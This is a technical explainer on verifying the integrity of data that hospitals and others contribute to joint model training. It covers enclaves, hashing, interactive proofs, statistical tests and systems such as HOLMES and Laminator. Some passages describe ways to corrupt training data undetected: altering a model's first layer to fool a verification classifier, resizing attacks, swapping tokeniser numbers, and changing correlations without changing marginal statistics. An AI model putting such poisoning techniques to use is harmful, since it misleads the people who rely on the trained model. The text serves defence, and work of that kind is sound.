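To reject a correct count only once in a thousand runs, the program must tolerate a difference of 69. It then reliably detects only changes that affect at least about 138 rows, because noise can bring the difference from a smaller change back within that tolerance. The test's detection limit, the smallest share of altered records it reliably detects, is therefore about 0.5 percent of B's table.

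The limit worsens quickly as B declares more. If one patient can affect twenty counts, B has to divide ε among them, and each count then needs noise of scale 200. To keep the whole declaration failing only once in a thousand runs, the tolerance for each count must rise to nearly 2,000 rows. The age bands are an exception. Each patient belongs to only one band, so the bands together use no more of ε than a single count. B can avoid the tolerance by publishing a noisy copy for its partners and sealing the exact declaration with the table. The enclave then compares exact figures, and no person outside B sees them.

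### Three hospitals, three errors

Suppose Hospital A exports 60,000 rows and correctly declares that count. Its staff then copy the file to the encryption computer, whose disk fills up at the end of row 41,250. The encryption software seals the shortened file and gives it a valid authentication tag. The file parses, and every remaining row is sound. The program rejects the table because it counts 41,250 rows and A declared 60,000.

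At hospital B, an intruder changes 300 zeros in the last column of the file to ones between export and upload. No range or cross-field rule protects that column. The program counts 4,350 returns where B declared 4,050, and rejects the table. If the intruder had also changed 300 ones to zeros, the count would have matched but the hash would not have. An intruder who could use B's signing key could make a new declaration, so B should sign on a separate machine and send the commitment as soon as it exports the table.

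At hospital C, the error is in the query that produces the table. It looks for second stays only on the same ward, so it marks 600 of 10,000 patients as having returned when 1,300 did. C uses this table to compute its declaration of 600 returns, then seals the file without further error. The program counts 600 returns, finds that the hash matches, and accepts the table.

The program computes the declared statistics *f* from the table *D* and accepts if *f*(*D*) = *s*, where *s* is the set of declared values. C calculated *s* from the same *D*, so its table would have passed whatever it contained. The comparison tests whether the table changed between the two calculations, not whether it was true at the time of the first. A contributor that invented its patients would also pass, but its partners would have a signed false statement that they could use if an auditor later inspected its archive.

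The test covers more if honest contributors calculate the declared figures from an earlier stage of the data. If C had taken the number of returns from its billing system, it would have declared about 1,300, and the mismatch would have exposed the faulty query, probably in the dry run. But two systems within a hospital often count slightly different things. Billing, for example, may treat a transfer between buildings as a new stay. A figure from another system is therefore better used for a warning in the dry run than for an exact condition in the enclave.

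### The file and its source

The program has the whole file, so it can compute any of its properties exactly. But contributors and their partners usually care about the source, meaning the patients and events the file is supposed to describe.

| Property of the file | Related property of the source |
|---|---|
| 6 percent of rows have a 1 in the last column | 6 percent of C's patients returned |
| No two rows are identical | Each row describes a different real stay |
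| Every admission date falls in 2025 | The stays took place in 2025 |
| 52 percent of rows describe women | C left out no group of patients |

Verifying a property of the source requires evidence that did not pass through the contributor. Theorists have worked out how much evidence is needed in a simplified setting. A verifier can draw random samples from a probability distribution *p* over *k* possible values and wants to know whether *p* has some property. A prover knows *p* completely and will answer questions about it, but may lie. In this analogy, *p* corresponds to C's real patient population and the prover to C.

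Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur proved in 2018 that, even with the prover's help, a verifier needs on the order of √*k* samples of its own to verify that *p* is uniform, meaning that all *k* values are equally likely. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the result. Only one distribution on *k* values is uniform, so the verifier can work out in advance how an honest prover would reply. It can generate those replies itself, so a protocol that needed fewer samples would also work without a prover. But a verifier working alone is known to need about √*k* samples. With far fewer, it rarely draws the same value twice, and then it can't tell a uniform distribution over all *k* values from one that covers only half of them. For a million possible combinations of age, sex and diagnosis, √*k* is 1,000.

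Canonne and colleagues found that the opposite claim is far easier to verify. If the prover says that *p* is a long way from uniform, the verifier needs only a constant number of samples, however large *k* is. The protocol is a guessing game:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin.
2. On heads it draws a value from *p*, and on tails it draws one from the uniform distribution.
3. It sends the value to the prover, who must guess which way the coin fell.

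If *p* really is uniform, the value carries no information about the coin, and the prover guesses right half the time whatever it does. If *p* differs from uniform by a total variation distance of ε (half the sum of the differences in probability over all values), the best strategy succeeds with probability

(1 + ε)/2

Suppose *p* is uniform over half of the values, so that ε = 0.5. The prover guesses "heads" whenever the value belongs to that half. This guess is right every time the value came from *p* and half the time when it did not, so the prover is right 75 percent of the time. If the verifier plays 100 rounds and accepts when the prover gets at least 63 right, it errs less than 1 percent of the time, whether *p* is this distribution or uniform over all the values. Without a prover, a verifier would need on the order of *k*/log *k* samples to tell distributions close to uniform from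 those far from it.

Canonne and colleagues argue that this is the more useful claim in practice, since nobody pays for data that look like uniform noise. They extend the game to two provers who each hold a dataset and want to show that the two datasets differ. The verifier again needs only a constant number of samples, so the protocol could suit a buyer looking for complementary sources.

In every version, though, the verifier needs some genuine samples. Without them, it could not distinguish a prover with a bad source from one with a good source, because both could send exactly the same messages. The hospitals have no such samples for C, because everything they know about C's patients comes from C. An outside auditor could supply them by picking, say, 50 random rows of the sealed table and looking for the patients in C's archive. If C had invented a tenth of its rows, all 50 would be real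 only about once in 200 audits (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). To find patients whom C left out, the auditor would have to pick people from the archive and look for them in the table.

Samples from an archive are private, and the verifier in the guessing game sends them to the prover unaltered. In a paper from April 2026, revised in November, Du and colleagues study protocols in which neither the verifier's messages nor its verdict reveals much about any one sample. If the verifier sends only random bits, an existing method makes the verdict private and multiplies the number of samples by at most about 1/ε, where ε is again the privacy parameter. In protocols with one message each way, keeping the verifier's coin tosses secret brings no advantage if ε is on the order of 1/√*s* or smaller, where *s* is the number of samples, and the chance of failure is similarly small. Privacy this strong makes the verifier's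 message depend so little on its particular samples that the prover could largely predict it. Secret coins do reduce the number of samples when privacy is very weak, with ε at least on the order of log *s*. The November revision withdraws the earlier version's claims about a related class of protocols, private interactive arguments, because of an error.

### Proving a proportion to an outsider

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways for a trainer to prove a property of its training data, such as that half of the records describe women, without showing the records. These protocols are useful to a customer or regulator outside the joint run, who has only the finished model and the trainer's claims about the data. An enclave program that has the whole file can check the property directly and doesn't need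 them.

One way to check the proportion is to infer it from the model. The verifier trains 1,000 models on samples of its own data with different proportions, then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from the weights in a model's first layer. The researchers set the classifier to accept 5 percent of the models that lacked the required proportion. On American census data, it accepted every honest trainer whose records were all female or all male. When the requirement was an even split, to within ten percentage points, it accepted only 14 percent of honest trainers. On X-rays of hands, it accepted 43 percent for an even split.

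A dishonest trainer can also fool the classifier by slightly altering a model's first layer and retraining the later layers to restore accuracy. On a network of scientific citations, this worked every time against the original classifier. Including altered models in the classifier's training stopped the attack there, but on the census data the improved classifier still accepted as many as 35 percent of the altered models for some proportions. The paper counts the improved method as robust, which seems generous given the census results. Training the 1,000 models took between 50 and 173 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and the verifier needs to do this only once for each dataset.

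Cryptography eliminates false acceptances and rejections but requires much more computation and communication. The trainer splits its data into random shares, as clients do in Prio, and sends one share to each of two servers that must not collude. The servers jointly compute the proportion and then train the model on the same shares. The trainer takes no part in the computation because the researchers used a less demanding kind of protocol, in which a participant could reverse the result by flipping its own share of the answer. For small models, the joint training took 18 to 35 minutes per trainer and sent 229 to 1,438 gigabytes between the servers, while computing the proportion sent only 0.01 gigabytes. Nearly all the overhead therefore comes from proving that the model was trained on the data whose proportion the servers had computed.

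The third method tries inference first and uses cryptography as a fallback. If the verifier fixes false acceptances at 5 percent, rejected trainers can appeal to the cryptographic protocol, which reduces false rejections to zero. If the verifier fixes false rejections instead, it spot-checks some of the trainers it accepted. The combination saves the most where inference works well. For an even split in the census data, about six in seven honest trainers would have to appeal.

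None of the three methods establishes that the records are true. Duddu and colleagues note that the cryptographic protocol can't stop a trainer from entering a "wrong" dataset. They consider this harmless because, if the substitute has the required proportion, so does the data used to train the resulting model. That is reasonable if the regulator's rule concerns only the proportion, but invented records with the required proportion of women would also satisfy such a rule.

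In 2023 the researchers decided against using enclaves, partly because every participant would need the hardware, but a year later some of them built an enclave version. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reads a dataset inside an Intel enclave, hashes it, computes a proportion, and has the hardware sign the hash and the proportion together. The result is exact, so it has no error rate. Hashing and signing added 0.36 percent to the running time on census data and 2.05 percent on a set of face photographs, compared with doing the same work in an enclave without them. Laminator does not allow floating-point numbers in its signed statements, which avoids the rounding problem described above.

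A second enclave trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset and the finished model. A customer who finds the same dataset hash in both statements can conclude that the model was trained on data with the stated proportion. This step added at most 0.32 percent. Laminator can sign anything a Python program can compute, but it relies on certificates from organisations the verifier trusts to establish where the data came from. For the hospitals, a health authority might certify that a file with a particular hash came from C's archive, and the evidence would then be as reliable as the authority's inspection.

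### Tying the checked table to the trained one

A check is useful only if the program trains on the same data it checked. If the program reads a file from an ordinary disk once to check it and again to train, the machine's owner can replace the file between the two readings. The hospitals' 100,000 short rows fit easily into the enclave's memory, so the rule of parsing each table only once also prevents this substitution.

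Large text collections may not fit, and training code usually reads their records from disk in random order. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, hash each record at the moment the training code reads it. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order of reading, so they multiply the individual hashes together:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*dₙ*, *n*) (mod *q*)

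Here *q* is a very large prime and *dᵢ* is the record at position *i*. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. Including the position exposes an owner who returns record 7 when the program asks for record 12. A contributor is more likely to have declared an ordinary hash of the file, so the system can also sign a statement that both hashes came from the same data.

Each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds to hash this way. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on a large collection of novels, hashing raised the time from 401 to 425 minutes. It added more time when they calculated a simple distribution over the same collection, which took 577 minutes instead of 332, because there was little other computation for the hashing to run alongside. With the whole dataset in memory, one ordinary hash was enough and added a few seconds in both cases.

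Some organisations will not let their data leave their own machines, even when encrypted. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets each organisation train locally. For every step, the hardware signs a record containing hashes of the input, the code and the output. An auditor links the records wherever the output of one step matches the input of another, which gives a graph of the whole training run. If someone skips a step or alters data between steps, a link is missing. For the dataset, the record contains the root of a Merkle tree, a hash built from the hashes of small blocks, so that the system can verify each block as it reads it. The system combines the root with a salt.

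The design relies on the hardware to protect the computation from interference but not to keep it secret. An attacker who reads the protected memory still can't forge a record, because a separate chip holds the signing key. Existing processors need small firmware changes to support this fully, so the researchers emulated part of it. Training throughput fell by less than 12 percent. An auditor could process the records of 100 participants over 1,000 rounds in 19 seconds. Guo and colleagues state that they do not aim to detect data poisoned before training begins. If hospital C ran its faulty query before the first signed step, the graph would be complete but the return rate would still be wrong.

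Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, want to verify training runs even when the trainer may control the whole machine. For every update to the model, their software records a hash of the batch of data, and fingerprints of the model's parameters and the optimiser's state before and after. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so removing an entry breaks the chain. The software repeats a random sample of updates and checks that the recorded data produce the recorded result. If it repeated 1 percent of the updates and a trainer had falsified 300, the sample would miss all 300 about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the trainer had falsified only one, the sample would miss it 99 percent of the time.

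For a model with two billion parameters, the recording made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier with access to the model and data can also check whether a particular record was in the training data. Contributors could use this to confirm that the trainer did not omit their data. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or extract the secrets of a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses hardware for a similar purpose. It keeps the model and the checking code in an enclave, sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU outside, and recomputes a random part of the GPU's results.

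### Processing after the check

Even when the hashes match, the model may not learn from the records the program checked. Training code almost always transforms data first, and each transformation can change the statistics the contributor declared.

Suppose hospital A declares 60,000 rows and 8,100 returns, a rate of 13.5 percent, and the program confirms both. The training code then drops every row without a weight. Patients in A's intensive care unit are too ill to stand on a scale, so all 4,800 of the unit's rows lack a weight, and 1,440 of those patients returned. The model trains on the remaining 55,200 rows, which have a return rate of 12.1 percent and include no intensive care patients. The declaration and the comparison were both correct, but they apply to the table before the rows were dropped.

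Resizing an image can completely change what it shows. If a program shrinks a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction, it discards 99 percent of the pixels. A contributor who knows this can choose the remaining 1 percent to form a different picture. The large image looks normal and has a normal histogram, but the model trains on the small one. Resizing methods that average neighbouring pixels make this attack much harder.

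With text, the risk is in the tokeniser, which turns text into the numbered pieces a language model reads. The support companies might check complete conversations and then cut them to the length their model accepts, which would remove the assistant's final reply from the longest ones. Someone could also alter the tokeniser so that "approved" and "refused" swap numbers. The text file and its hash would stay the same, but the model would learn the wrong answers.

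Chantasantitam and colleagues cover these steps with further signed statements. One contains the hashes of a dataset before and after preprocessing, and the statement about training includes a hash of the tokeniser. A verifier can follow the hashes from the sealed file to the finished model and confirm which code ran at each step. The contributors still have to read that code, because the hardware would sign code that drops intensive care patients just as it would sign any other code.

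The program should therefore run its quick checks again on the processed data. The hospitals can also run the agreed processing code in their dry runs and declare two sets of statistics, one for the file they seal and one for the table that the model will receive. Hospital A would then see 4,800 rows disappear before it sealed anything. This only works if the processing gives the same result every time. Training code for images often crops each picture at random, so a contributor would need the random seed to declare the result in advance, and the seed would also reveal which pixels the model will receive.

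## Comparing a contribution with a reference population

Hospital C declared 600 returns and the enclave counted 600, although 1,300 of C's patients had come back. To detect the error, the program needs a figure that C did not supply. Hospitals A and B both recorded a return rate of 13.5 percent, so C's 6 percent stands out when the program compares the three tables. A reference population is an outside distribution used for such a comparison.

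### Where a reference comes from

A census is the most independent source, since no contributor helped produce it, but hospital patients are older and sicker than the residents it describes. National statistics on hospital stays would suit the three hospitals better, where they cover the same fields. Both sources are public, so a contributor that invents its patients can draw their ages from the same figures the program will use.

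The other contributors' tables cover the relevant population, and nobody outside the enclave can look up their statistics. The program should compare each hospital with the others rather than with the pooled table. Hospital A supplies 60 percent of the pool, so if its ages were all ten years too high, the pooled mean would rise by six years and the apparent gap would be only four. Agreement between hospitals is weaker evidence if they use the same software, because one faulty export tool could lower the return rate at all three.

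If a contributor sends data every month, its earlier batches can serve as the reference. Comparing a new batch with them catches sudden changes, such as Google's −1 outage, in which one value became more common. It misses faults that were there from the start, such as the one in C's query, which would produce 6 percent every month. If the program compares each batch only with the previous one, it also misses slow changes, such as twelve monthly rises of 0.3 years that add up to 3.6 years.

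### Tests for means, spreads and counts

Two honest samples from the same population rarely have identical averages, so the program has to decide how large a difference chance could explain. Four classical tests do this for different statistics.

| Test | What it compares | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| z-test | Two means, with variances known in advance | (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*σ*₁²/*n*₁ + *σ*₂²/*n*₂) |
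| t-test | Two means, with variances estimated from the data | (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂) |
| F-test | Two variances | *s*₁² / *s*₂² |
| Chi-squared test | Counts in categories with expected counts | Σ (*O*ⱼ − *Np*ⱼ)² / (*Np*ⱼ) |

*x̄* is a mean, *n* is a number of rows, *σ*² is a known variance and *s*² is an estimated variance. The variance measures spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. In the last row, *O*ⱼ is the number of rows in category *j*, *N* is the total number of rows, and *p*ⱼ is the category's share of the reference population.

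The program rejects the table if the result exceeds a critical value *T*. For a one-sided z-test at the 5 percent level, *T* is 1.645, because two samples from the same population give a higher result 5 percent of the time. This test detects only a mean that is too high. To detect a mean that is too high or too low at the same level, the program compares the absolute value of the result with 1.96. With thousands of rows, the z-test and the t-test give practically the same answer.

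The denominator in the first two formulas is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. It is about 0.26 percentage points for the difference between C's return rate and the combined rate of A and B. The actual difference is 7.5 points, or 28 standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

The F-test can catch a contributor that fills gaps with the column's average. If C does this for a fifth of its creatinine values, the mean stays the same but the variance falls by about a fifth, far more than chance would produce in 10,000 rows. However, the test's usual critical values assume a bell-shaped distribution. Creatinine has a long upper tail, so the test would reject tables from honest contributors much more often than 5 percent of the time.

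Other measures compare the whole distribution of a number. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of values at or below *x*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two such curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

*KS* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

*W* = ∫ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| d*x*

Adding 50 years to 2 percent of the ages changes the first distance by at most 0.02, and a larger increase would not raise that limit. The second distance can change by one year (0.02 × 50), so it is much more sensitive to a few large errors.

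### How much corruption a test can miss

Suppose someone adds an amount *δ* to a share *e* of the records in a contribution. The mean rises by *eδ*. If the contribution and the reference each have *n* records and a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error is *σ*√(2/*n*). A z-test will therefore reject an average case only if

*eδ* > *T* × *σ*√(2/*n*)

For two sets of 20,000 records with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 0.1. If each alteration adds 1, the altered share must exceed 1.645 × 0.1 / 1, or about 16 percent, for the test to flag the set. With two million records in each set, the standard error is 0.01 and the limit falls to about 1.6 percent. A hundred times as many records thus make the test only ten times as sensitive, and the number of altered records that can pass rises from about 3,300 to about 33,000.

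At exactly these shares, the test is as likely to accept as to reject, because chance raises the observed difference as often as it lowers it. For the test to reject 95 percent of the time, the shift must be twice as large, which requires altering 33 percent of the smaller set or 3.3 percent of the larger one.

Larger errors are much easier to notice. If one of C's wards records weights in pounds, a patient of 75 kilograms appears to weigh 165 kilograms, a shift of 90 kilograms. With a standard deviation of 18 kilograms, the standard error between C and A is 0.19 kilograms, and the limit is about 0.36 percent of C's table, or 36 rows. This calculation assumes that the two hospitals' patients otherwise weigh the same on average.

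### Running the tests under cryptography

An enclave can compute all these statistics in ordinary code. Duddu and colleagues' enclave system already signs joint statistics, such as how often each outcome occurs in a subgroup, and a test needs only a little more arithmetic. For organisations that don't trust the hardware, *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023; first posted November 2021) presents a cryptographic protocol for the same job.

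HOLMES combines secure multiparty computation with zero-knowledge proofs. It has five steps:

1. Each party loads its dataset twice, as random shares for the joint computation and as commitments for the proofs.
2. The parties reveal which tests they want to run.
3. Each party proves that its two copies are the same.
4. Each party proves to every other party that it calculated its own counts, means and variances correctly.
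5. The joint computation combines these statistics where a test involves several parties, and reveals only whether each test passed.

The fourth step accounts for most of the time saved. Each party already knows its own data, so the others only have to verify its arithmetic, which takes less work than doing it jointly. The running time grows in proportion to the number of parties, rather than with the square of that number, as it would if they ran everything as one joint computation.

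The parties load their data before they learn the tests, so nobody can adjust a dataset to pass. If a party sees the tests, pretends that its network failed and asks to start again, it must continue with the data it first loaded. The hospitals, by contrast, read the program before they seal their tables. They could recover part of this protection by approving a long list of tests, exchanging commitments to their tables, and only then letting the program draw a few tests at random.

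#### The consistency check

A dishonest party might load good data for the proofs and other data for training. To prevent this, the party first picks a secret random number *r*. All the parties then toss coins jointly to choose a number *β*, and compute from the shares

*ρ* = *r* + *x*₁*β* + *x*₂*β*² + … + *x*ₙ*β*ⁿ (mod *p*)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are all the values in the dataset. The party proves that its committed copy gives the same *ρ*. The number *r* hides the data. If the copies differ, the two formulas agree for at most *n* choices of *β* out of the *p* that are possible, and *p* is about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Even with a million values, a cheat would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts.

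#### A random sketch for many fields

Some questions involve several fields at once, such as whether a bank's customers have the expected mix of ages, jobs, marital statuses and education levels. In the bank data that Chang and colleagues used, these four fields have 37,500 combinations. A cryptographic count must not reveal which combination a record belongs to, so the straightforward method updates all 37,500 counters for every record, which would take about 100,000 seconds, or more than a day.

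HOLMES uses a random sketch instead of a separate counter for each category. Suppose the counts in three categories differ from the expected counts by 3, −2 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 14. If each difference is multiplied by +1 or −1 at random and the results are added, the total is 0, 2, 4 or 6, ignoring the total's sign. These four values are equally likely, and the average of their squares is (0 + 4 + 16 + 36)/4, which is also 14. The square of one random total therefore estimates the sum of squares.

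The protocol averages the results from 200 sets of signs, which Chang and colleagues found accurate to within a factor of about 1.1. For each record, it computes only the 200 signs for that record's combination and adds them to 200 running totals. A short keyed formula generates the signs, so nobody needs to store them. The parties choose the keys jointly after loading their data; otherwise, a party could plan alterations that cancel out in every total.

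The sketch is less sensitive to deviations in small groups than the ordinary chi-squared test, because it estimates Σ(*O*ⱼ − *Np*ⱼ)² without dividing each term by the expected count. A surplus of 50 customers therefore counts the same in a group of 100 as in a group of 10,000, whereas the chi-squared test gives the surplus in the smaller group 100 times the weight. Parties that care most about small groups should test those groups separately.

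The sketch also does not reduce the number of records that a comparison needs. Canonne and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that deciding, without a prover's help, whether two unknown distributions over *k* values are equal or far apart takes on the order of *k*^(2/3) samples from at least one of them. That is about 1,100 samples for 37,500 combinations. For a million combinations it is 10,000, the size of hospital C's whole table.

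#### Costs

Chang and colleagues timed a plausible set of tests for two banks that want to train a joint model on telemarketing records. Each bank had 41,188 rows with 21 fields and a 36-core server.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Loading the data for the proofs | 0.27 |
| Range checks on all fields | 5.40 |
| Chi-squared test on age | 0.76 |
| Chi-squared test on age, job, marital status and education | 22.3 |
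| t-test on call duration | 0.12 |
| Consistency check | under 0.01 |
| Total, for 82,376 rows | 29.19 |

With two to ten banks, general multiparty computation took 77 to 264 times as long. Half a minute is short compared with most training runs, and the three hospitals' 100,000 rows have fewer fields. For tables of this size, running time is not a strong reason to leave out distribution tests, even without an enclave.

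#### The corruption experiment

To find out how much corruption the tests can detect, Chang and colleagues drew 40,000 values from a normal distribution with mean 17 and standard deviation 10, and split them at random into two halves. They then changed records in one half by one unit each, one record at a time. The altered half failed the chi-squared tests once about 5 percent of the records were changed, the z-test and t-test at about 10 percent, and the F-test at about 13 percent. The sketched chi-squared test gave results close to those of the ordinary one.

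The formula above predicts 16 percent for the z-test, not 10. The results probably differ because the two halves did not start with equal means. A gap of 0.06 in the direction of the alterations would explain the difference, and gaps of that size are common when the standard error is 0.1. The real bank records showed the opposite effect. The altered half started with the lower mean, so the first alterations brought the halves closer together and the test failed later. A single run therefore gives only a rough estimate of the limit.

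The chi-squared figure warrants more caution because the researchers computed the reference distribution from the same dataset before they altered it. The figure shows how the test responds to damage, but not how often it would reject honest data from a different bank.

HOLMES also leaves its users to choose the tests, and Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to do so. They suggest fixing a list of permitted tests or limiting the number of tests, because repeated verdicts can reveal a partner's exact figures.

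#### Later systems

*CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a clinical study correctly calculated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or a comparison of regression models. The paper demonstrates the system on simulated data about Huntington's disease and on laboratory measurements of HIV. Its main addition is a proof for each patient that the calculation included or excluded that patient's record. HOLMES treats a dataset as a whole and has no comparable proof.

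Such proofs could bring in evidence from outside the contributor. If hospital C left out patients who had a bad outcome, one of them could discover the omission by asking for a proof. No patient exists to request a proof for an invented record, so the method is better suited to exposing omissions than fabrications.

### Large tables and many tests

Tests of this kind check whether two populations are exactly the same, and with enough data they almost always detect a difference. Suppose 52 percent of the reference population are women and 52.5 percent of a contributor's patients are. With 10,000 rows the chi-squared statistic is about 1, well below the critical value of 3.84. With a million rows and the same percentages it is about 100, and the program rejects the table because of a difference of half a percentage point.

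Google ran into this problem with its production data. Breck, Zinkevich and colleagues found chi-squared tests too sensitive at that scale and preferred the largest change in any single value's frequency:

*d* = max |*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ|

Here *p*ⱼ and *q*ⱼ are the shares of value *j* in the two datasets. In the example, *d* is 0.005 for both table sizes. People without training in statistics can also understand a threshold such as "no value's share may change by more than one percentage point." However, the measure can miss large relative changes in rare values. A diagnosis could rise from 0.1 to 1 percent of patients, a tenfold increase, and stay within that threshold. In a field with thousands of rare codes, even replacing every code with another might not trigger an alert.

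As with other checks, running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, even in small tables. If the hospitals apply three independent tests to each of eight fields at the 5 percent level, a sound table fails at least one test 71 percent of the time. The usual remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the 24 tests, which raises the one-sided critical value from 1.645 to about 2.87. In the example with 20,000 records, this raises the detection limit from 16 to 29 percent. Each added test makes the others less sensitive, so there is reason to run only a few that are relevant to the model.

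At Meta, Shankar and colleagues faced the same problem with datasets of at least 20,000 fields. Testing every field at the 5 percent level would produce about 1,000 false alerts for each daily batch. Differences between weekends and weekdays added more false alerts, because a sound batch from Monday looks wrong beside Sunday's. Many fields also rise and fall together, which added to the number of alerts. For example, separate fields may record whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, and a single change sets off alerts for all of them.

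The GATE method groups correlated fields. For each field it computes six statistics, including the mean, the share of missing values and the Wasserstein distance from the previous batch, and measures how far each one is from its average over the past week. It then averages these differences within each group and compares the results with those from the most similar earlier days.

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE and several simpler methods on two datasets. They set each method's threshold so that it caught 90 percent of the batches that made a retrained model perform worse, then measured its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct. The best method's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on one dataset and 1.3 times on the other. These ratios are rough, because each dataset covered only about a month and the first had about five bad days under the strictest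 definition of failure.

GATE also needed at least a week of batches before its alerts were very informative, and hospitals that contribute once have no such history. Shankar and colleagues cite an industrial study in which most engineering teams ignored validation alerts. Ignoring alerts is wasteful, but it limits the harm from false alarms. That protection is lost when a program rejects every contribution that triggers an alert.

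### Honest hospitals that differ

Better statistics cannot remove false rejections that arise because the populations really differ. If A's patients may honestly weigh up to *h* kilograms more or less than C's, the program has to tolerate that gap, and the condition for noticing an error becomes

*eδ* > *h* + *T* × *standard error*

With *h* = 3, the limit for weights in pounds rises from 36 of C's rows to about 370. More data would lower it very little, because the limit is still 3/90, or 3.3 percent, when the standard error is zero. If C's patients really are 3 kilograms lighter than A's, the errors must first offset that difference, so about 700 rows could be wrong before the test is likely to fail. The limit of 1.6 percent for two sets of two million records likewise holds only if the honest populations have almost exactly the same mean.

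How much a contribution differs from the others is also a poor guide to whether its data are useful. In *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025) studied 12 large American hospitals that might share intensive-care records to predict deaths. For each pair of hospitals, they trained a simple classifier under multiparty computation to tell which hospital a record came from. If the classifier did no better than guessing, the two datasets were similar.

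When each hospital added records from the hospital most similar to it, predictions improved at 10 of the 12. When each added records from the two or three most similar, predictions improved at all 12. Similarity was not a reliable guide everywhere, though. At one hospital the similarity score correlated poorly with the benefit of adding data, and choosing partners at random might have been better. Matching hospitals by their patients' sex ratio worked very well for a few, but the typical gain was smaller and some models got worse. A program that rejected a table for an unusual share of women would therefore have been using a weak signal.

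The study assumes that nobody submits false data, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would detect an invented table. The classifier could detect combinations of fields that look odd even when each field looks normal, but it would also detect differences in how two honest hospitals code the same diagnosis.

The hospitals' most valuable data may come from the contributor that differs most. If C were a cancer centre, a quarter of its patients might return within thirty days, and a rule based on A and B would reject the only table from which the model could learn about those patients. The hospitals could agree on a wider tolerance for C before they seal anything. C might misuse that tolerance, but A and B can at least confirm that C is a cancer centre without seeing any patient records.

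## Corruption that leaves the checked statistics unchanged

Even with a perfect reference for hospital C, the program could accept a corrupted table. If the hospitals knew C's true mean age, share of women and number of returns, C's table could match every figure and still teach the model something false. The argument is short:

1. The program reduces a table *D* to certain quantities *T*(*D*), such as counts and averages, and its verdict depends on nothing else.
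2. A sound table *D* and a corrupted table *D*′ can have the same quantities, so that *T*(*D*) = *T*(*D*′).
3. The program therefore treats both tables alike. It either accepts the corrupted one or rejects the sound one.

This holds on any hardware and for any threshold, because moving a threshold affects both verdicts in the same way. If the program adds random noise, both tables have the same chance of rejection. The only remedy is to compute a quantity on which the two tables differ, such as a hash of the file. But the hash doesn't help if C computed it from the corrupted table, as with C's faulty query.

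### A treatment that stops working

Take a table of 10,000 patients, half of whom received a treatment and half of whom recovered:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Not treated | 1,500 | 3,500 |

Seventy percent of the treated patients recovered, against 30 percent of the untreated patients. Someone then changes the recorded outcome of 1,000 treated patients who recovered and 1,000 untreated patients who did not. Each combination of treatment and outcome now has 2,500 patients, and the recovery rate is 50 percent with or without treatment.

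For two yes-or-no fields, the correlation is

*r* = (*P*₁₁*P*₀₀ − *P*₁₀*P*₀₁) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

where *P*₁₁ is the share of patients with both properties, *P*₀₀ the share with neither, and *P*₁₀ and *P*₀₁ the shares with only one. The overall shares of treated and recovered patients are *p* and *q*. Before the change, *r* is (0.35² − 0.15²)/0.25 = 0.4, and afterwards it is 0.

A fifth of the outcomes are now wrong, but the outcome column still contains 5,000 recoveries, so its mean, variance, histogram and all other marginal statistics (those of one field alone) are unchanged. Changing the outcomes of 2,000 patients in each group would make the treatment look harmful, again without altering any marginal statistic. With both totals fixed at 5,000, the number of patients who were treated and recovered can be anything from 0 to 5,000. This gives 5,001 versions of the table, with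 correlations from −1 to 1, that no single-field check can distinguish. Distinguishing them requires a joint statistic, which describes two or more fields together.

### Slipped rows and exchanged labels

Errors of this kind also happen by accident. If a clerk sorts the creatinine column in a spreadsheet without sorting the others, patients get other patients' values, but the column's statistics stay the same. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) reconstructed studies that used gene activity to predict which cancer drugs would help a patient. In one study, the gene names were off by one row from the measurements, so the published list named the wrong genes.

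In another case, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were swapped for the 22 cell lines used in training. The groups had 12 and 10 members, so the swap barely changed their sizes. The clue was a cell line in the "sensitive" group that was named for its resistance to the drug. The test data had looked suspicious earlier because the study reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients, while its stated source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Clinical trials were already using this research to assign patients to treatments.

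Many trials make their groups equal in size, which removes even that warning. *Helping Patients with COPD Transition from Hospital to Home* describes a trial that assigned patients with a chronic lung disease to a support programme or usual care in a 1:1 ratio. The first published analysis found that the programme reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits. NEJM Journal Watch reported that, after the researchers corrected a programming error, patients in the programme had 1.4 such events in six months, against 0.7 under usual care. Swapping the two labels in such a trial reverses the conclusion but hardly changes the size of either group.

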